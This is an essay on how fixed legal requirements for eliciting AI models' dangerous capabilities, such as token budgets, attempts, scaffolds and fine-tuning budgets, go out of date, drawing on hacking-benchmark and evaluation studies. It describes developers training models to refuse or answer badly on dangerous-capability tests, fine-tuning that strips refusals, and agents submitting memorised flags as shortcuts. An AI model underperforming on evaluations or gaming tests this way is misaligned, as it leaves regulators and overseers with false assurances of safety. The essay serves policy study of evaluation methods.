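# How fixed requirements for testing AI capabilities go out of date, and how law can update them

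## What a rule on capability testing can fix

Companies that build AI models, and a few government institutes, test those models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a pathogen. The results depend on both the model and how hard the tester tries. A model that fails when a tester types in a question may succeed when given tools, more time and a second attempt. Lawmakers who want to rely on such tests must therefore decide how much effort to require and whether to express that requirement as a number. A number is easy to check, but it goes out of date as testers find better methods, unless someone updates it.

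The tester's effort to bring out the most that a trained model can do is called capability elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for risks of this sort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also counts further training of the model as elicitation. An elicitation mandate is a rule that sets how thoroughly a tester must do this work. If it names a figure or a particular method, it is a fixed mandate.

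### One model and one puzzle

InterCode CTF is a collection of hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Puzzle 79 gives the solver a public key and an encryption script. The solver has to break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, three times and submit a hidden piece of text called the "flag".

Suppose a tester uses a bare prompt, pasting the puzzle into a chat window and taking the first reply. The model may be able to identify the right attack, but the attack requires exact arithmetic on very long numbers, and the model has no tool for calculating. A modest-sized model will probably fail, and the tester will learn little about what it could do with a computer.

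*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download, in a scaffold. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The model could type commands into an isolated computer, read the output, try something else and submit a flag for checking. With up to 20 such rounds, it solved, on average, 58% of 36 InterCode puzzles in a single attempt.

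The next thing to enlarge is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. (A token is a fragment of a word.) Wei and colleagues limited rounds instead of tokens, which has much the same effect. More rounds helped only up to about 40, and in many of the long runs the model kept issuing the same command. Extra attempts from a fresh start also helped, but having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure helped more.

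Finally, a rule can fix the budget for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The budget is the computation or money a tester may use on this training before the test. The team ran the model once through 54 practice puzzles and trained it on the records of the 33 it solved. The retrained model did better on puzzles outside the practice set. The whole procedure, including testing, took 7.1 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Training for twice as many passes over the same records partly backfired because the model's answers became less varied, so additional attempts gained less.

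The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting 58%, using no more than eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. That figure compares success in any of several attempts with success in a single attempt. The comparison is fair for an attacker who is cracking a file on his own machine, because he can try as often as he likes and will know when he has succeeded. But an attacker facing a login page that locks after a few wrong guesses cannot use most of the cheap methods.

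More effort does not always raise the score, either. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with far more money, perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, and retrained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss for hacking and for biology. The biology scores rose clearly, partly because the retrained model no longer refused to answer; the released version had scored zero on one test only because it refused. In hacking, the gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. The study with the $36 budget therefore found the larger improvement in hacking, most likely because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and never refused the hacking tasks.

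The effect of raising token budgets is just as uneven. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally publish. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the spread was wide and there were only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, an increase from about 16 million to 30 million tokens raised scores by 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger budget gave one model almost no benefit on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. A drafter who fixes one setting for every model and task will therefore require wasted effort in some tests and too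 little effort in others.

### The settings, one by one

A legislator or regulator could fix at least seven things. The clauses below are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Sample clause | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | "The tester shall put at least 1,000 different questions to the model in each risk area." | The file of questions, the log of replies, and how many questions are near-copies |
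| Attempts per task | "The tester shall allow ten independent attempts at each task and report whether any succeeded." | The number of run records for each task, and the scoring method |
| Token budget | "Each attempt shall have a limit of at least ten million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning." | The limit in the test code, and the token totals on the bill |
| Fine-tuning budget | "The tester shall spend at least $50,000 of computation on further training in the risk area." | Invoices, training logs and the training data |
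| Named scaffold | "The tester shall run the model in version 2 of the scaffold named in the Schedule." | The version and contents of the software |
| Tester hours | "Specialists in the risk area shall spend at least 200 hours on the test." | Timesheets, contracts and qualifications |
| Interval between tests | "The developer shall repeat the tests every six months while the model is on offer." | Dates on the reports, and the version of the model |

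Some of these are harder to draft than they seem. A token budget, for example, can mean several things. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not the tokens of a second model that grades the answers. Other evaluators cap only the output, the number of turns or the elapsed time, and it is not obvious how to convert these limits into total tokens. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to roughly 16 million tokens. A rule could avoid this problem by setting the limit in money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used the records of finished runs to apply a cap of $0.80 per task, and removed the points of any run that had cost more. An inspector with the same records could repeat the calculation.

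Attempts per task are easier to define, but testers have not settled on a number. Wei and colleagues' comparison lists three attempts in the original Cybench study, twelve in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and thirty in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American institutes allowed ten in their joint test of OpenAI's o1.

A setting can also invalidate a test even when everyone follows the rule. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security quiz, SecEval, whose official settings allowed a model five tokens per answer. The cloud service that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so every request returned an error message, and the automatic grader counted stray letters in those messages as answers. The resulting score was 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens. If a rule had prescribed five tokens, an inspector would have found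 the failed test fully compliant. The paper recommends specifying such settings in the code that runs the test as well as in prose, which for a regulator would mean publishing or collecting that code.

More generally, nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table is evidence that the tester made an effort, but very little of it shows whether the effort was any good. Tester hours are the clearest example, since 200 hours of work by a mediocre team may reveal less about a model's capabilities than 20 hours by an excellent one. Fine-tuning budgets have the same problem. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their improvement in biology to removing refusals and training with a web browser, but another tester could spend the same amount of money without doing either.

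### Figures and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) bases the distinction on timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a regulator or court decides what a standard requires afterwards, case by case. A requirement to make ten attempts at each task is a rule. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a standard by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A tester can follow the rule by making ten attempts, but to meet the standard she has to find out what good testers currently do, and she may have to defend her answer later.

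Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but leave everyone less sure of what complies. For model testing, they firmly favor broad principles, at least for now. They argue that the science is young and that elicitation is an especially hard part of it. The best approach can differ a good deal between models, and the people who know which techniques suit a given model mostly work for its developer. They would therefore keep detailed methods out of statutes, regulations and voluntary technical standards.

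But the developer also has the most to gain from a low score. Schuett and colleagues list misaligned incentives among their assumptions about AI developers, and where a company's interests diverge from the public's, their framework favours prescribing specific behaviour or overseeing the company closely. Their recommendation therefore depends heavily on oversight. A regulator that cannot tell thorough elicitation from a token effort gains little from a rule that requires the "state of the art", and may be better served by one that sets a crude number.

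*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a law that sets no figure for testing. Developers would instead have to state the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have adequately elicited the model's capabilities, and justify each one to outside experts. If the justification failed, development would stop. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by criminals, provided that testers get more access than the public does, including the right to fine-tune the model. For harm that a model might cause acting on its own, they see no present way to do so, because testers would have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do. The scheme usefully moves the burden of proof onto the developer, but the outside experts still need some idea of what counts as adequate elicitation.

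Wei and colleagues suggest that evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. An inspector could check this from a graph. However, McFadyen and colleagues point out that a score can also level off because of a time limit or a poor scaffold. They would prefer evaluators to report the whole curve of score against tokens rather than a single result.

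### The pacing problem

The worry that law will lag behind technology is much older than AI testing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, is a standard collection on it. Marchant argues there that many laws assume technology stands still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them have become slower. Lyria Bennett Moses's earlier *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) was more sceptical of the general complaint and divided it into four problems. A new technology may call for a new law, leave people unsure how an old law applies, make an old law reach too far or not far enough, or make an old law obsolete. For a fixed mandate, the last of these is the main risk. Everyone would still know what "ten attempts" means and whom it binds, but a test with ten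 attempts might no longer be very informative. How quickly lawmakers could correct the figure depends on where they put it. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes longest to update, that voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties must agree, and that the speed of regulators varies by country.

### Who is covered, and how to test

Legally binding figures for how thoroughly testers must elicit a model's capabilities are very rare. The numbers of test questions China requires for generative AI services come closest, but they mainly concern forbidden content, not the most a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, which gives detail to the AI Act, relies largely on standards rather than figures. Most of the debate is about academic proposals, such as Barnett and Thiergart's, and companies' own policies. Those policies often use standards too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b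 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", with OpenAI deciding what was reasonable.

Some well-known figures in AI law are coverage thresholds, which determine who must comply, though they are easily mistaken for testing requirements. The EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both used the amount of computation that went into training a model to identify which models attract extra duties. These thresholds do not specify how many attempts or tokens to allow in a test.

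Even a figure for fine-tuning can be a coverage threshold. Wei and colleagues mention California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which counted a modified model as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning stayed within a set amount of computation. The bill used that amount to determine which models it covered, and did not require testers to use that much computation when fine-tuning.

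Coverage thresholds are still useful evidence, because legislators have had to think about how to revise them, and the same legal procedures could revise a testing figure. But a computing threshold goes out of date when developers learn to build capable models with less computation, while a fixed testing requirement can fail even if the model hasn't changed, because someone has found a better way to use it.

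## What it means for a testing requirement to go out of date

A tester who follows a fixed mandate may get a lower score from a model than an attacker using the same model. The mandated score is the result under the settings the rule prescribes, while the attainable score is the result under the best methods a specified actor could use today. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the actor must be specified: the absolute limit of a model's ability has become very hard to find, so developers increasingly ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of the model in a given time.

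Some gap between the two scores exists on the day the rule takes effect, because no tester finds everything. Staleness is the part of the gap that has opened since. Suppose the attainable score was 35% at the start and the mandated score 30%, and two years later they are 62% and 30%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 32, so 27 points of it are staleness. In symbols, with A(t) for the attainable score and M(t) for the mandated score t months after the rule begins:

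staleness = [A(t) − M(t)] − [A(0) − M(0)]

The gap can open when someone finds a better or cheaper way to use an existing model. It can also open when developers release models that make better use of a large budget than earlier models could, so that an old limit hides more of their ability. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until late 2025, since many models struggled to keep track of their progress or recover from mistakes. More recent models have made productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allow. AISI cannot fully separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffold, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold. A token limit that was sensible for hacking tests in early 2025 could therefore be badly out of date a year later.

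### Similar failures with other causes

Lawmakers can also choose a figure that is inadequate from the start. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". If so, any figure that a legislature enacted that year would already have fallen short, by an unknown amount. A quicker amendment procedure does little to help those lawmakers, because they don't know what to change the figure to.

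A developer who trains to the test causes a different problem from staleness. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes whole development pipelines built around standardized tests and argues that any metric degrades under that pressure. Developers usually want a high score, but on a test for dangerous capabilities they want a low one, so they might train the model to refuse the questions they expect or answer them badly. The score on the required test then falls while the score the model could attain stays the same, which widens the gap between them. A tester can distinguish this from staleness by changing the questions and the settings separately. If new questions under the old settings raise the score, the developer has probably trained to the test. If the old questions under new settings raise it, the settings are out of date.

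When a benchmark becomes too easy, by contrast, the gap closes because both scores approach 100%. This has begun to happen to AISI's collection of short hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. Such a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but its results don't give false reassurance.

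*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists saturated benchmarks, leaked test questions and optimization pressure as forces that will undermine "any static evaluation". That is a fair reason to keep updating tests, but a regulator still has to find out which force is affecting a test, since new questions will not fix an outdated token limit.

### The argument in four premises

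The case against fixed mandates runs as follows:

1. A model's score depends on the elicitation settings.
2. The best available settings change within months.
3. The text of a rule changes more slowly than that.
4. A pass under old settings misinforms whoever relies on it.

If the first three premises are true, a gap will open between the two scores. If the fourth is also true, the gap will be a problem for the law.

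Premises 2 and 3 are about relative speed. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) makes the strong claim that evidence that would stay valid for years in other fields may be obsolete in AI within months or even weeks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, disputes the related claim that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. One can agree with the article and still accept premise 3. Perhaps legislatures should move slowly, but then they have a reason to keep short-lived numbers out of statutes.

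### How far scores depend on settings

There is strong evidence for the first premise. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, for $19,000, in a second harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

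The better result also cost less, so a rule that set only a minimum spend could not have guaranteed it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. A rule that fixed the reasoning effort but not the harness would have left open the setting that affected the score more.

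OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own result for Astra supports the same conclusion.

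Not every setting matters on every test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to ten million added about 0.3 points. But when they split the same total budget across ten separate attempts, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The 78% counts the best of ten answers, so it applies only if the user can recognise the best one.

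Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that scaffolds and extra computation can achieve only what the underlying model allows, and they accept much of it. They note that most of the impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance levelled off within the tested budget, apparently because the model lacked the necessary ability. If a model is weak enough, then, testing it with a low token limit misses very little of what it can do. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from errors, as in programming, mathematics and hacking. Hacking is one of the main dangers that governments test for, so the first premise holds in at least one area that matters.

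### When a pass misinforms

A model passes a test for dangerous capabilities by scoring below a threshold set by the regulator. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, people infer that if evaluators cannot get a model to perform well on the test tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. But if the evaluators' elicitation is poor, a model can pass despite having the capability, which is a false negative.

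Results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, show how badly a fixed testing requirement can fail. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With far larger budgets, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. If a rule had allowed ten million tokens and treated completing the attack as the danger line, every model AISI tested would have passed, and the results would not have shown which of them could complete the attack with a larger budget.

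On hacking and software tasks, AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are likely to include the attacks a regulator most wants to know about.

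A pass under an outdated testing requirement can still be correct. It is wrong only when the danger threshold lies between the model's score under the required method and its score under the best available methods. If the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 5% under the required method and 37% under the best methods has rightly passed. An outdated requirement may therefore produce correct results for weak models for years, then a wrong result for the first model capable enough to reach the threshold.

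People tend to drop the settings when they repeat a test result, so we can't rely on readers to discount a pass from an outdated test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A pass does tell readers something true if they read it as "this model failed when given ten million tokens". But after Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. A minister reading a one-page summary could also miss a difference in settings.

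The main objection to the fourth premise is that an old test can still serve as a minimum or as a trend line. A model that crosses the danger threshold under poor settings can do at least as much under better ones, so even a very old test can show that a model is dangerous, though passing it is no longer good evidence of safety. An old figure for testing effort can also remain as a minimum, provided that someone expects testers to do more. Barnett and Thiergart would keep running tests even where nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, because the results are informative, but they would not let developers cite those tests as evidence of safety. The objection fails for a statute that allows any model to go on sale once it passes, because such a statute treats meeting the minimum as evidence of safety.

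AISI limits its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It measures the "80% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. AISI says that the limit understates what models can do, but without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

The trend line at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens shows that models are improving, but it is a poorer guide to how fast. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models benefit more from the extra budget. The line also does not show how close a model is to danger, since the larger budget raises the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets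 across a wide range, so that the comparison does not depend on one small budget. An old setting can therefore remain useful for comparing models, as long as release decisions rest on a newer one.

### Four forms of staleness

In the simplest case, a testing requirement goes out of date because the token budget it sets is too small. In AISI's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A regulator can fix this by raising the budget in the requirement.

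Raising the number in a testing requirement does not fix it when testers have abandoned the method it prescribes. Evaluators used to get better answers by showing a model several worked examples, so that it would reason step by step. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that examples drawn from the benchmark's own dataset now significantly lower the scores of models already trained to reason. A rule requiring five worked examples would once have improved elicitation but would now harm it. Requiring fifty would be no better, so the regulator has to replace the clause.

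Sometimes the method and the model stay the same, but attacks become easier to carry out. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford a budget that only a rich organisation could afford before. Expertise also becomes easier to get. Goemans and colleagues note that once someone knows the recipe for a scaffold, it spreads freely. Whether the requirement is out of date then depends on which attackers the regulator is worried about. The budget it sets for testing may have been too low from the start to match a hostile state, and may still be adequate for a casual attacker. It is out of date for a criminal group between the two, because that group can now afford more than it could before.

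Finally, a rule may require testers to pay for a step that no longer yields useful information. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that explicit instructions to reason step by step bring minimal benefit to reasoning models, which do so anyway. Repeated attempts may also be becoming less useful on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across ten attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks where they tried it. On FrontierMath, which had a small sample, three recent models did slightly worse with the budget split. This waste doesn't create a gap between the two scores, so the definition above doesn't cover it. It counts as staleness when the useless step uses money or specialists' time that would otherwise have gone into a better one.

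### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up, though not wildly. A rule fixes the budget at 10 million tokens per attempt. That is the limit to which AISI ran some older models on its simulated network attack, before it ran newer ones to 100 million. On the first day, an outsider can afford exactly the same amount. His affordable budget then grows fourfold a year, through falling prices and better software. After T months the rule's figure is too small by a factor of

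4^(T/12)

which is 4 after one year and 16 after two.

Suppose also that the model scores 30% under the rule and that each doubling of the budget adds 8 points. A budget that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so the attainable score after T months is 30 + 8 × (T/6). After 24 months, the outsider can use 160 million tokens. Those four doublings add 32 points, so he can reach 62%. If the danger line is at 50%, he crosses it in month 15, while the official result is still 30%.

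| Months since the rule began | Tokens the outsider can afford per attempt | Score if every doubling adds 8 points | Score if each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 20 million | 38% | 38% |
| 12 | 40 million | 46% | 42% |
| 18 | 80 million | 54% | 44% |
| 24 | 160 million | 62% | 45% |

In the last column, returns flatten. The first doubling still adds 8 points, but the next adds 4, then 2, then 1, so the score can never exceed 46%, however much the outsider spends. The pass is therefore still correct after two years, even though the rule's budget is still 16 times too small.

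The result therefore depends on the shape of the curve, and real curves differ. AISI found that each doubling of tokens on its hacking tasks gave about the same absolute gain, as in the third column. To illustrate the danger, the institute describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the invented model would reach 51.5% after two years and would not cross the line until month 23.

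Software engineering looks more like the last column. Raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved results by about 25% in AISI's tests, but gains on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly stopped by 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues check for flattening by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. They call the remaining growth weak if it is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The 8 points per doubling in the example would be about 27 points per tenfold increase.

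The starting assumption that the outsider can afford only 10 million tokens probably makes the rule look better than it is. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any criminal could pay today. For such a criminal, much of the gap would come from a mistake lawmakers made when they wrote the rule, and only the rest from the rule going out of date.

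### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes failures like this as a general hazard of regulating new technology. Lawmakers often cannot write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that they expect to track the purpose. The rule is misspecified when the proxy fails and the rule's effects no longer serve its purpose. The article borrows the idea from AI safety research, where engineers have the same trouble telling a system what they want. In the invented example, the purpose is to find out what an outsider could do with the model, the proxy is a test with 10 million tokens, and the effect is an official score of 30% for a model that can reach 62%.

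A proxy doesn't have to be perfect. The article uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55, which is wrong for some drivers but worth having because it is easy to follow and enforce. A fixed testing budget is also worth having, as long as it stays roughly in line with its purpose.

LawAI's account of American export controls on supercomputers shows how a proxy can stop serving its purpose. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Foreign manufacturers were soon selling machines of that power commercially, so the controls hurt American companies but did little to keep such machines from other countries. The Clinton administration raised the threshold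 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could exceed any limit by linking machines that each fell below it, so changing the limit could not fix the problem. Four of the six increases came in 1999 and 2000, when clusters were already making the measure meaningless. The government kept using MTOPS as its measure until 2006. LawAI estimates that the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

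The export rule had two of the problems that threaten a fixed mandate. At first the figure was too low, and officials could amend it. Then engineers replaced the method that the figure measured, but officials kept amending the figure. The outdated controls were too strict and cost American manufacturers sales, so those companies had reason to complain. An outdated elicitation mandate, by contrast, is usually too lenient. The developer is often the first to know that the test is out of date, but it has little reason to tell the regulator because the outdated test is cheaper and easier for its model to pass.

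## How quickly new elicitation methods change a model's score

Premise 2 of the argument against fixed mandates is that the best available settings change within months. A direct test would have skilled testers try every few months to raise the score of one finished model on one fixed set of tasks. None of the main published studies does quite that. Some compare two set-ups at about the same time, which shows how large a gain can be but not how soon it arrives. Others form a series over several years, but the teams used different models, so the series mixes gains from better models with gains from better methods.

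### Measuring a technique in training computation

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may be very different gains, so they used training computation as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and a technique raises its score to p*. They estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that scores p* without the technique. The ratio C′/C is the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

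Toolformer trained a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model then beat GPT-3, a much larger model without those tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so by this estimate the tools helped on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation. The extra training took about 0.1% as much computation as the small model's original training.

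Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by as much as training with more than 5 times the computation would, and some by as much as training with more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although a few techniques made each answer a hundred times more expensive to produce. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little trust in any single estimate. They also note that the gains often apply to only one kind of task, so a model with a gain of 20 on arithmetic is not necessarily as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation.

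The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques can matter a great deal. It does not show how quickly they change a model's score, because it compares techniques from several years and does not follow any one model through time. Later results give some idea. One of the larger gains in the survey, more than 26 on a language test, came from showing the model a few solved examples. As the last section noted, examples drawn from a benchmark now lower the scores of models trained to reason. If a regulator had copied the survey's most effective techniques into a rule in December 2023, within three years the rule would have required a step that lowers those models' scores.

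### InterCode-CTF from 2023 to 2025

Published scores on InterCode-CTF, a collection of high-school hacking puzzles, rose from 40% to 95% in fourteen months. The original paper, in October 2023, reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. An agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 that September, and in December *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported 81 of 85. The four teams used different models and left out different puzzles, so these scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from better scaffolds.

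Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade also tested several models and set-ups on the same 85 puzzles. In the plain set-up, the model could issue ten commands and see only its last five steps. The improved set-up gave it a full history, more software, up to 30 turns and a planning step. It also used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short thought before each action.

| Set-up | Model | Attempts | Puzzles solved, of 85 |
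|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Plain | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Plain | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Plain | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Improved | GPT-4o throughout | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |
| Improved | GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 71 |

GPT-4o's score rose from 26 puzzles solved to 79 without any change to the model. Extra attempts account for some of the gain, since ten attempts in the plain set-up raised the score to 43. The other 36 puzzles came from the scaffold, which allowed only five attempts. No single part of the scaffold was decisive. Cutting the turns from 30 back to ten lowered the score by four puzzles, and dropping the planning step lowered it by three.

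Better models helped too. In the plain set-up, o1-preview solved more puzzles in one attempt than GPT-4o did in ten. But GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 71 puzzles in the improved scaffold when o1-preview did the planning. The team solved three puzzles, including the RSA puzzle described at the start (puzzle 79), only after switching to a more powerful model for the planning.

The version of GPT-4o that the team used dates from August 2024 and the paper from 3 December, so the whole gain came within four months of the model's release. This supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because ReAct, which the team considers its most significant improvement, had been public since at least March 2023. Anyone testing GPT-4o on its first day could have used it, so a rule that prescribed the plain set-up would have been bad from the day it took effect. Most of the gap between 26 and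 79 existed at the start and is therefore not staleness as defined in the last section.

Turtayev and colleagues mention an even faster case. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which models did poorly. By June, Google's Project Zero had redesigned the agent and raised the score from 5% to 100% on one type of task and from 24% to 76% on another. Turtayev and colleagues attribute the gains to the agent's design, but they don't name the models used in either test. Scores may again have risen this quickly because so little effort went into the first test.

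The InterCode scores should be discounted somewhat. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent submitting flags that belonged to other puzzles, and suspected that parts of the benchmark had been in the models' training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles may have been easy. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) classifies only 64% of the flags recovered on InterCode by the median of six models as genuine solutions, and the rest as shortcuts. These problems affect comparisons between set-ups of the same model less, because a memorised flag is available in both, but extra attempts give the model more chances to submit one by chance.

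The $36 experiment described earlier, which Wei and colleagues ran in May 2025, is the best controlled of the InterCode results because the team began with one model and made every improvement itself. But it too compares set-ups at a single time. Two months later, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that InterCode-CTF was "largely saturated", with little difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. On a finer-grained set of security skills, the newer models were clearly better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the twelve hardest challenges. The InterCode series therefore ends because the puzzles became too easy for leading models, just when a longer record would have been useful.

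Part of the problem is that every team designed its experiment differently. AISI's own elicitation methods were also inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so it spent two months standardising them. Under its checklist protocol, researchers first set a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They develop the method without using test material, look for and fix egregious failures, and try the known prompting techniques before concluding that a model cannot do something. They also match their methods to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of a particular kind of attacker.

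The protocol has researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI says this is to avoid duplicated work, but it also matters for premise 2. Failed methods are less likely to be published, so a survey of published techniques will probably overstate how quickly elicitation improves. AISI's public summary of the protocol gives no fixed amounts of effort and describes the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms".

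### Inference, systems and assets

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues used the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, which they divide by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model works. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or military hardware. Most of GPT-4o's improvement on InterCode was a systems gain, and the extra attempts added a smaller inference gain.

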